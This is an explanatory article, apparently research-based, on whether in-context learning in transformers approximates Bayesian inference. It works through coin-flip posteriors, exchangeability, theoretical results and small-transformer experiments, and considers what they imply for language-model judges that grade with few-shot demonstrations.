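# Is in-context learning in transformers approximately Bayesian, and does it matter for evaluators?

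## What is in-context learning, and what would make it Bayesian?

In-context learning occurs when examples or information in a prompt improve a language model's performance on a task without changing the model's weights. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that compute each prediction by combining information from earlier positions in the text. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the billions in a large model, so that the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text. To generate text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The probability it assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token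 given the tokens before it.

Nothing in that procedure is specific to any task. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, did many tasks better when the prompt included a few worked examples. The paper calls these examples demonstrations, and compares prompts with none, one, and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The usual way to adapt a model to a task at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on thousands of labelled examples.

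Brown and colleagues named the effect in-context learning and deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training. The Bayesian account treats this difference as a matter of degree. It holds that the demonstrations are evidence about which task the prompt poses, and that the model's predictions shift roughly as if it were updating the probabilities of the candidate tasks by Bayes' rule. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning as other ways to interpret the same behaviour.

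Demonstrations also appear in the prompts of judges, language models that people use to grade, compare or accept the outputs of other systems. In the judge that Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied, each demonstration held a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a Yes or No verdict. Here is an invented prompt on that pattern, with two labelled examples and one item to grade:

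```
Does the generated answer match the reference answer? Reply Yes or No.

Question: What is the man holding?
Reference answer: a guitar
Generated answer: an acoustic guitar
Verdict: Yes

Question: Why did the girl run to the door?
Reference answer: to greet her father
Generated answer: because it was raining
Verdict: No

Question: Where does the dog sleep?
Reference answer: on the sofa
Generated answer: in the living room
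Verdict:
```

The judge's verdict is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability as the next token. The last item is hard to grade because the generated answer is compatible with the reference but vaguer, and the instruction does not determine the verdict. The two examples are only weak evidence of how strict the grader is, and a different pair might have suggested the opposite. Ahmad and colleagues found that judges' verdicts do change with their examples. To tell whether they change by the right amount, we need a standard for how much a few examples should count.

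### Ten flips of a coin

Take a coin whose probability of heads, $\theta$, nobody knows. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that a person should assign to the possible values of $\theta$ after some flips:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{flips}) = \frac{p(\text{flips} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{p(\text{flips})}$$

The term $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the probabilities before any flip. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible; statisticians write it Beta(1,1). The term $p(\text{flips} \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed flips if $\theta$ were the true value. For 7 heads and 3 tails it is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. The left-hand side is the posterior. Because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, and the denominator rescales it so that the total probability is one. The result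 is $1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, or Beta(8,4). Each head adds one to the first number in Beta(1,1), and each tail adds one to the second.

A language model predicts tokens, so the quantity to compare it with is a prediction. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the next observation, averaged over the posterior:

$$p(\text{heads next} \mid \text{flips}) = \int_0^1 \theta \; p(\theta \mid \text{flips})\, d\theta = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.667$$

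With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of an outcome simplifies to its count plus one, divided by the total count plus the number of possible outcomes, here $(7+1)/(10+2)$. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) applies the same add-one rule to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, with separate counts for each preceding symbol.

The raw frequency of heads is 0.70, so the prior has moved the prediction slightly towards one half. The prior has a larger effect when data are scarce. After a single head, someone who predicts with raw frequencies gives tails a probability of zero, while the Bayesian gives it one third. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, both predictions round to 0.700.

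Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior, though. Someone who has handled many fair coins might start from Beta(50,50), and the same ten flips would bring their prediction to 57/110, or 0.518. Both people follow Bayes' rule exactly. So "the Bayesian prediction" is undefined until someone specifies a prior. Engineers don't write a prior into a language model, so if a model behaves as though it had one, the prior must have come from training.

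For the judge, the unknown is the marking standard rather than the coin's bias. If $x$ is the item to grade, $y$ the verdict and $D$ the demonstrations, the same averaging gives $p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$, where $\theta$ is now a marking standard. Here $p(\theta \mid D)$ is a posterior over tasks. "Bayesian neural network" usually refers to a posterior over the network's weights, a meaning that Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) explicitly disclaim in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*.

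### When order should not matter

The 8/12 depends on how many heads came up, not on the order of the flips. Seven heads followed by three tails give the same posterior as any shuffled version, because the likelihood is a product of the same ten factors.

This happens in a predictor that works flip by flip, as a language model does. Under the add-one rule, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The products are equal even though the individual predictions differ. Exchangeability means that the joint probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its items. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent, as *Deep de Finetti* (2023) points out. Under the add-one rule, for example, a first head raises the probability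 of a second from 1/2 to 2/3.

By de Finetti's theorem, if a model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, and this holds for sequences of every length, then under mild conditions its probabilities match those of a Bayesian. This Bayesian treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter and has some prior over that parameter, though nobody needs to have built that prior into the model. The condition has to hold for every length because a short sequence can be exchangeable without being a mixture of independent draws. For example, if both balls are drawn from an urn with one red and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, but no mixture of independent draws can rule out both two reds and two blacks.

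Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the theorem to make the question testable. They argue that, on data consisting of independent draws, in-context learning amounts to Bayesian inference of this kind if and only if the model's own sequence probabilities are exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) likewise states that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the distribution defined by the transformer itself is exchangeable, which the exchangeability of the coin's flips does not guarantee.

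Bayes' rule alone does not require indifference to order, which comes from the assumption of independent draws. A Bayesian who thinks somebody may have swapped the coin halfway through should give the later flips more weight. Order can also matter in a judge prompt. If the first example sets out the marking rule and the rest illustrate it, shuffling them changes what the prompt means. But when the examples are graded items in arbitrary order, exchangeability is the natural assumption, and a judge that gives different probabilities after a shuffle has departed from it.

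### The price of a wrong probability

Suppose a model sees the 7 heads in 10 and predicts heads with probability 0.60, while the Bayesian with the uniform prior gives heads 0.667. The standard score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If heads comes up, the model loses 0.737 bits and the Bayesian loses 0.585. If tails comes up, the model does better, losing 1.322 bits against the Bayesian's 1.585. Weighted by the Bayesian's own probabilities of two thirds for heads and one third for tails, the expected loss is 0.932 bits for the model and 0.918 for the Bayesian.

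The difference, about 0.014 bits, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the Bayesian's distribution to the model's: the extra expected log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is the true one. For a true distribution $p$ and a prediction $q$ the formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it rises sharply with overconfidence. If a model predicted heads with probability 0.99 here, the divergence would be 1.3 bits. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that if the data come from the Bayesian reference, a model's total excess log loss over a sequence is, on average, exactly the sum of its KL divergences at each step.

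A small divergence is weak evidence of Bayesian behavior unless the obvious alternatives do worse. Predicting with the raw frequency, 0.70, uses no prior, yet it is only 0.004 bits from the Bayesian prediction, closer than the model's prediction of 0.60. Log loss is also a poor guide to verdicts. If the Bayesian judge gives Yes a probability of 0.51 and the actual judge gives it 0.49, they reach opposite verdicts even though the divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

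### Three claims that share a name

When researchers call in-context learning Bayesian, they may mean any of these:

1. The model's predictions equal a posterior predictive distribution exactly.
2. The model's predictions are close to a posterior predictive distribution in KL divergence.
3. The network computes a posterior internally and uses it to make its predictions.

Exact equality is the easiest to refute, since one reliable failure is enough. An experimenter can shuffle exchangeable examples and check whether the prediction changes, or test the martingale property, which requires that a model's prediction stay the same, on average, when it first generates more data and conditions on them. No finite set of prompts can confirm exact equality. Falck and colleagues expect a pretrained model to satisfy such rules only approximately, because nothing in the transformer's design enforces them.

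Refuting equality with a single prediction is also hard. The model that predicted 0.60 after 7 heads in 10 flips looked slightly wrong, but a Bayesian with a Beta(5,5) prior predicts exactly that, since (5+7)/(10+10) = 0.60. Testing for equality requires looking at how predictions change across many prompts. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the same Bayesian would predict 0.682, so a model that still predicted 0.60 would be following some other rule.

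Showing that a model is approximately Bayesian, rather than exactly so, requires a stated reference prior, a stated range of prompts, and a measured divergence compared with that of simpler predictors. Chlon and colleagues argue that failures of exchangeability rule out exact equality but not closeness, which seems logically right. They gave coin-flip sequences to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and mixed 1% of an even split into its predictions to keep the score finite. After 256 flips, the adjusted predictions were 0.020 bits per flip from a Bayesian reference, but raw frequencies do just as well by then. The informative comparison is at four flips, where the model's predictions, averaged over orderings of the flips, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw frequency.

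Good predictions, exact or approximate, do not show that the network computes a posterior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) presents a Bayesian model that predicts a transformer's outputs almost perfectly without access to its weights. This is strong evidence that the transformer's predictions are close to Bayesian, but because the model doesn't use the weights, its success doesn't show how the transformer computes those predictions. In the coin example, the add-one rule gives the exact Bayesian prediction using only two tallies and a division, and one may reasonably argue about whether a network that keeps those tallies "has" a posterior.

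A single prediction also doesn't determine the posterior. Beta(8,4) and Beta(80,40) both give 0.667 for the next flip, but after one more head the first moves to 0.692 and the second only to 0.669. To estimate the posterior, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had a small transformer, trained on coin flips with a uniform prior, continue a sequence many times, and recorded the share of heads in each completed run. The distribution of those shares approximates the posterior that the model's predictions imply. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it was close to the correct posterior, Beta(6,28). This method recovers far more about the posterior than one prediction can, but it still uses only the model's outputs.

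Evidence for internal computation has to come from the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with letters from hidden Markov models, processes that move among unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. The posterior over the unseen state usually holds more information than the probabilities of the next letter, so the two can be tested for separately. A linear readout of the activations explained between 83% and 99% of the posterior's variance at the best layer.

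A readout shows only that the information is present, so Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use it. They overwrote that part of the activations with the values for a different posterior, and the models' predictions moved towards the ones that fitted it. A randomly chosen posterior had no such effect. They concede that the next-letter probabilities contained in the posterior may be what drives the change. They also found that readouts from intermediate layers often predicted the next letter better than the models' final outputs did, so a network can contain a good posterior and still predict less well than that posterior allows. Such tests require access to the activations, but an evaluator who rents a closed model as a judge sees only its outputs.

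## Why would training on next-token prediction produce a Bayesian predictor?

We might expect a transformer to predict roughly as a Bayesian would because pretraining, the long first stage of training, lowers its log loss on ordinary text. If the training sequences come from many tasks and aren't labeled by task, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a year before GPT-3, for networks that carry a memory through a sequence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) worked through it for prompts in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*.

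### Two coins in a bag

A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80%. To make a training sequence, someone picks a coin at random, flips it many times, and writes down the flips but not which coin it was. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 start with heads, 400 from the 80% coin and 100 from the 20% coin. Among those 500, the second flip is heads about 320 + 20 = 340 times, or 68% of the time.

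A predictor whose only input is "heads" has to give the same probability in all 500 cases. Its average log loss is lowest, at 0.904 bits, when it predicts 0.68, the actual frequency of heads on the next flip. Predicting 0.8 raises the average loss to 0.962 bits, even though 0.8 is the correct probability for the 400 sequences from the 0.8 coin.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 400/500, so the posterior predictive probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A predictor can therefore match the Bayesian prediction by fitting the training counts, without anyone labelling the coins.

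This works after any run of flips. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After the 7 heads and 3 tails of the earlier example, the odds are 256 to 1 and the prediction is 0.798, compared with 0.667 for the Bayesian with a uniform prior. So two networks with the same design and loss function should make different predictions from the same flips if they were trained on different coins. *Learning Source Structure* compares two such transformers on sequences from the two coins. The one trained on those coins had a total loss over 256 flips that was 2.293 bits lower than that of the one trained on uniformly drawn biases. The gap between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

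For the general case, let $\tau$ be the task, $P(\tau)$ its distribution in training, and $\xi(x)$ the overall probability of a training sequence $x$, averaged over tasks. For any predictor $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}[-\log q(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}[-\log \xi(x)] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, q)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, so training can only reduce the second, which is zero only when $q = \xi$. And the next-token probabilities of $\xi$ are

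$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

where $x_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before the $n$th. This is a posterior predictive distribution whose prior is $P(\tau)$. Genewein and colleagues attach two conditions: the network must be expressive enough to represent $\xi$, and training must converge.

The result is simpler than it looks. Log loss is lowest when a model reproduces the conditional probabilities of its training data. Those probabilities are Bayesian here because the experimenters first drew a task and then drew a sequence from it. Most of the theory since 2021 has been about whether something similar is true of text, or about how far real networks fall short of the optimum.

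### When an engineer chooses the prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the argument into a method. They choose a prior over tasks, then repeatedly draw a task from it, simulate a small labelled dataset, hide some of the labels, and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the dataset. They prove that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's predicted distribution, plus a constant. After training, the network takes a real dataset as input and produces predictions in one pass.

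Their cleanest test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with an exact formula for the posterior. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. Aswadi and colleagues describe TabPFN, a successor to these networks, as the state of the art for prediction on small real-world tables.

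But Müller and colleagues had advantages that pretraining on text lacks. They knew the prior because they wrote it, and they could simulate as much data as they liked. They also removed positional information from the transformer, so the order of the examples could not affect its predictions. A language model needs that information because word order carries meaning.

### When the prior comes from text

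Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked what text would have to be like for the same argument to explain in-context learning. They assumed that each document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that governs how the document proceeds. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Formally, a concept $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, the same kind of process with unseen states that Balcells and colleagues used, and the training data is a mixture over concepts. To predict the later sentences of a document well, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

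Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Every line fits the biography concept, so a predictor that averages over concepts should shift towards it and answer "Polish". But real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the predictor also treats these jumps as evidence, possibly for the wrong concept. The textbook theorems on how posteriors converge don't cover data that come from a different distribution than the model assumes.

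Xie and colleagues deal with this by requiring the true concept $\theta^*$ to be distinguishable from every other concept $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the total evidence for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$ that the $k$ tokens of one example provide on average. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. Suppose an example provides 3 bits for the true concept, and the start and separator together provide at most 2 bits against it. The odds on the true concept then at least double with each example, so ten examples multiply them by at least about 1,000. Under this condition, Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of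 examples goes to infinity. Where some concepts are too similar to distinguish, they instead bound the extra error, and this bound shrinks roughly as $1/k$ as examples get longer.

The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, which already makes its predictions Bayesian. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that language models are Bayesian, though people often cite it as if it did. Xie and colleagues' contribution is to show that the inference can still work when prompts are badly formed. Their guarantee covers the model's top answer but not the probability it assigns to that answer. It also holds only as the number of demonstrations grows without bound, so it doesn't apply to a judge given four demonstrations.

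They tested the idea on a synthetic dataset called GINC, which has 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) drawn from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory implies. When the training data came from a single concept, accuracy stayed flat however many examples the prompt held. Training on random transitions also failed to produce in-context learning, even though the data covered every possible pair of adjacent tokens, so the mixture of concepts mattered and not just the variety of the data.

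Some of the results fit the Bayesian account less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. The exact Bayesian predictor for this training data could also be sensitive to order, because it would read the prompt as one continuous document, in which order can carry information. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than distance from the exact posterior, so it can't show how much of the change was consistent with Bayes' rule. In one variant with more predictable text, the model did worse with a few examples than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interfered with the model's predictions.

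### How fast, and with what error?

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that it is unrealistic to assume exact fit and restrictive to assume hidden Markov models. They allow a much wider class of processes in which a hidden concept connects inputs to responses, and show that a perfectly pretrained model would perform Bayesian model averaging, another name for the posterior average derived above. Their more useful results are about the prediction error of this averaging.

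Compare the Bayesian average with a predictor that is told the right concept $z$ in advance. Over $t$ examples, the average extra log loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\log_2 \frac{1}{P(z)}$$

bits per example. With the two coins, $P(z)$ is one half, so not knowing the coin costs at most one bit in total, however long the sequence. With 1,000 equally likely concepts the total is about 10 bits, and for a one-in-a-million concept about 20. If a judge behaved this way, a common marking standard would take few demonstrations to pick out and a rare one could take many.

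For an imperfectly trained model, Zhang and colleagues add two error terms, one that shrinks as the network gets deeper and one that shrinks as the training data grows. They also connect Bayesian averaging to attention, the transformer's way of combining earlier positions. When the responses are linear in some features, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a modified form of attention computes the Bayesian average exactly. Ordinary attention matches the modified form, up to a constant factor, only as the number of examples goes to infinity. These results make it plausible for a transformer to learn Bayesian averaging, but they don't show that any trained transformer has learned it.

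Another of their results is that a pretrained model can still identify the concept from demonstrations with wrong labels if the inputs carry enough evidence about it. A judge that is little affected by a few mislabelled examples may therefore be updating correctly.

Later theory has mostly kept the same target and tightened the analysis. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, switch to squared error and split a model's expected error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the model's distance from the ideal predictor, and they show how it falls with the number and length of the training prompts. The rest is uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. When training mixes several types of task, they show that uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast, after only a few examples. But the proof covers a simplified transformer that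 gives every example equal weight, so the order of examples cannot affect its predictions, and the result is narrower than the title suggests. *Universal priors* (2026) covers sequences longer than any in training. Its theory assumes that a transformer follows an α-posterior on these sequences, which raises the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule, so that each observation counts for more or less than it should.

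### Where the argument stops

The prior in all these results is the training distribution, which may fit the task at hand poorly. A predictor can then follow Bayes' rule at every step and still predict badly. For example, the two-coin predictor can't conclude that a fair coin is fair, because its prior gives that possibility zero probability. Seeing three more heads than tails moves its prediction to 0.79, and over a long sequence the gap between heads and tails usually grows large enough to make it almost certain of one wrong bias. Its loss is then about 1.32 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for predicting that the coin is fair, and more data doesn't help.

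The prior also limits what a model can learn from examples. Genewein and colleagues pretrained networks on coins with uniformly drawn biases, then tried to turn them into the two-coin predictor with a prompt. This should be impossible for the ideal predictor, since flips narrow its posterior around a single bias and can't leave two separate peaks. In practice it failed even when they optimised the prompt as raw numerical vectors not limited to the normal vocabulary, while changing the weights could succeed. They also point out that prompts can't be expected to teach a task requiring behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture, though they concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model. In small-scale experiments on GINC, in-context learning also failed on concepts absent from training.

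Nobody can write down the prior for a language model. *Learning Source Structure* also suggests that when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no Bayesian predictor for the model to imitate, so in-context learning should stop matching Bayesian prediction.

Training may also miss the optimum. Genewein and colleagues reply that better models get closer to the Bayesian ideal, and a weaker version of that reply does not need a perfect model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should at least find the easy improvements. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, so training should already have found it. This is a reason to expect calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Calibration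 is a much weaker property than Bayesian updating, though, since someone who answers "50%" before every flip from the two-coin bag is perfectly calibrated without learning anything from the flips.

The network gets closer to the ideal only on average, because the KL divergence in the derivation is an average over training text. A mistake on a type of prompt that makes up a billionth of that text adds almost nothing to the loss. To handle this, Zhang and colleagues assume that no prompt is more than κ times as likely in use as in pretraining, and their error bound grows in proportion to κ. For a grading prompt in a format that rarely occurs in ordinary text, κ could be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. If a prompt has zero probability under the training distribution, the posterior predictive is undefined, but the network will still produce an answer.

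The GINC results suggest that, in practice, a model's loss on text like its training data is a poor guide to how well it infers a task from a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the largest transformer 84.7%, although the LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly worse (1.35 against 1.33).

### What happens after pretraining

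The argument so far is about pretrained models, but most judges in use have been trained further. Developers usually apply instruction tuning, which trains on examples of good responses to requests, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. Instruction tuning often keeps the log loss but changes the data, typically to requests with one approved response each, so the derivation would apply to a much narrower prior. Reinforcement learning replaces the log loss with an objective based on those rewards.

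In the two-coin example, suppose the model sees one head, guesses the next flip, and earns a point if it is right. Guessing heads 68% of the time, in line with the posterior predictive, earns 0.565 points on average, while always guessing heads earns 0.68. The reward therefore favours always giving the most probable answer under the posterior, and does not encourage the model to keep the probabilities themselves. A judge trained this way could still reach many of the right verdicts while its probability of "Yes" became a poor guide to how likely "Yes" is to be correct.

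The evidence roughly fits the idea that next-token training produces a Bayesian predictor. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the same questions from models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models trained with reinforcement learning were not. Reasoning step by step before answering disrupted calibration even in pretrained models, which is a concern for evaluators who have a judge model reason before giving its verdict.

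*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied updating itself by comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on tasks where the examples carry information the model could not otherwise have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Log loss worsened more than accuracy did. When the Gemma model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% while loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. One would expect this if tuning mostly preserved the ranking of the answers but distorted their probabilities. On ordinary capability benchmarks, where examples only need to elicit an ability the model already has, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

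The first set of results is probably the relevant one, because teaching a judge an unusual marking standard seems closer to predicting one person's opinions than to answering a capability benchmark. Sorensen and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for a few examples to override, or may train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer.

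They did find a remedy, and it supports the original argument. They went back to the pretrained models and trained them with log loss on many sets of examples, each from one source and in random order, which is close to the training described in the derivation. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training set, the resulting models had lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, these models had only 8 to 14 billion weights, and anyone can download their pretrained versions. Developers of closed models seldom release the pretrained versions, so an evaluator who uses a closed model as a judge usually can't compare the two to see how much of its ability to update the model has lost.

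## Do small transformers match the exact posterior when it is known?

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch can choose the prior, as Müller and colleagues did, and compare the network's predictions with the exact posterior. The match is often very close when every training sequence poses a new task. It breaks down when training reuses a fixed list of tasks, because the network can end up close to the Bayesian prediction for a prior it was not trained on.

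### Tasks too numerous to memorise

Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers with about 2.7 million weights on tasks of this kind. In the simplest task, each sequence reveals a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings are far too many to store, but the exact posterior predictive is simple because every output that has not yet appeared is equally likely. After ten pairs, each of the ten remaining outputs has probability 0.1.

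The paper's main score uses entropy, the log loss that a predictor should expect if its own probabilities are right. For ten equally likely outputs, it is 3.32 bits. The transformer's entropy was on average within 0.003 bits of the exact value. Since two different distributions can have the same entropy, the paper also reports the KL divergence between the transformer's distribution and the exact one, which was about 0.001 bits for inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence.

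In a second task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states. A header gives that model's probabilities, so the network only has to track the hidden state. The error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, the training length, and rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. It did not jump at step 20, which suggests that the network repeats one update rule and has not simply memorised 20 steps.

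These errors are tiny, but the pairing task is easier than the number of hypotheses suggests, because the exact answer requires only a list of the outputs used so far. The match also depends on the details of training. When Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures, they used a different transformer of almost the same size, and its error on the hidden Markov task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger.

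| Network | Pairing task (error, bits) | Hidden Markov task (error, bits) | Recall task (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The plain feedforward networks had as many weights as the transformers and received the whole sequence as input, but they failed on every task. Their failure does not show that attention is necessary, because LSTMs also lack it and matched the transformer on pairings. Mamba, a newer design without attention, carries a memory along the sequence and lets each input control what the memory keeps. It beat the transformer on the hidden Markov task.

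Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three operations: adding up evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. The recall task tests the third by showing the network a list of cue-target pairs and then asking for the target of a given cue. On their account, transformers can do all three operations, Mamba the first two, and LSTMs only the first. This fits the table, which has just one task per operation, but they concede that other training recipes might narrow the gaps.

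### Choosing between kinds of rule

The kind of rule never changes in those tasks, but *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes it uncertain too. Half of its sequences use an arbitrary pairing of 16 symbols. In the other half, the output is the input plus a constant, wrapping round after 15.

One pair fits a constant shift and an arbitrary pairing equally well. If the second pair shows the same shift as the first, the odds on a constant shift rise to 15 to 1, because an arbitrary pairing would produce that match only one time in 15. A third pair with the same shift raises them to 15 × 14 = 210 to 1. The constant shift becomes more probable, even though the prior doesn't favour it, because its probability is spread over only 16 possible functions, while the arbitrary pairing's is spread over about 2 × 10¹³.

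With ordinary numbers as symbols, a transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the exact entropy, and one with 152 million weights came within 0.005 bits. But when the symbols were randomly renamed in every sequence, with the key in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. A Bayesian who assumed every function was an arbitrary pairing would have roughly the same error. Increasing the network to 316 million weights only reduced the error to 1.17 bits.

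The random names alone didn't cause the error, which fell to 0.009 bits when the names stayed the same throughout training. Reading the key didn't cause it either, since a network trained only to do that reached 100% accuracy. A network trained to read the key and then add a constant reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Dalal and colleagues also tried rules that need no arithmetic, in which symbols swap in pairs, so if A maps to B, then B maps to A. The error was then 0.009 bits, even with new names in every sequence.

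So a network can apply Bayes' rule accurately to the rules it has learned to compute and still give no weight to a rule that made up half of its training data. If a judge updates well on one kind of marking standard, that is therefore weak evidence that it will update well on another.

### When the training tasks are a fixed list

The best-known early counterexample comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues' *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task is a vector $w$ of eight weights. An example is an input $x$ with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the network predicts the next output from up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution, then generated every training sequence from one of them.

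The loss was squared error, which the mean of the posterior predictive distribution minimises. There are two natural priors, and each gives a different mean. If the prior is the list of $M$ training tasks, the best estimate of the weights is an average over the list:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

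Each training task counts in proportion to how well it fits the examples. Later work calls this the memorising predictor. If the prior is instead the normal distribution that the list came from, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while pulling its weights towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ holds the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This generalising predictor doesn't depend on the training list.

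The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even in one dimension. Suppose training used only the slopes −1 and 1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.4, giving the examples (1, 0.4) and (2, 0.8). The squared errors add up to 1.8 for slope 1 and 9.8 for slope −1, so the memorising predictor gives slope 1 about nine million times the weight of slope −1, and its estimate is 1.000. Ridge regression gives 2/(5 + 0.25) = 0.381. The memorising predictor's prior rules out the right answer, as the two-coin predictor's prior did for the fair coin. A judge of this type would apply the nearest marking standard from its training when given an unfamiliar one.

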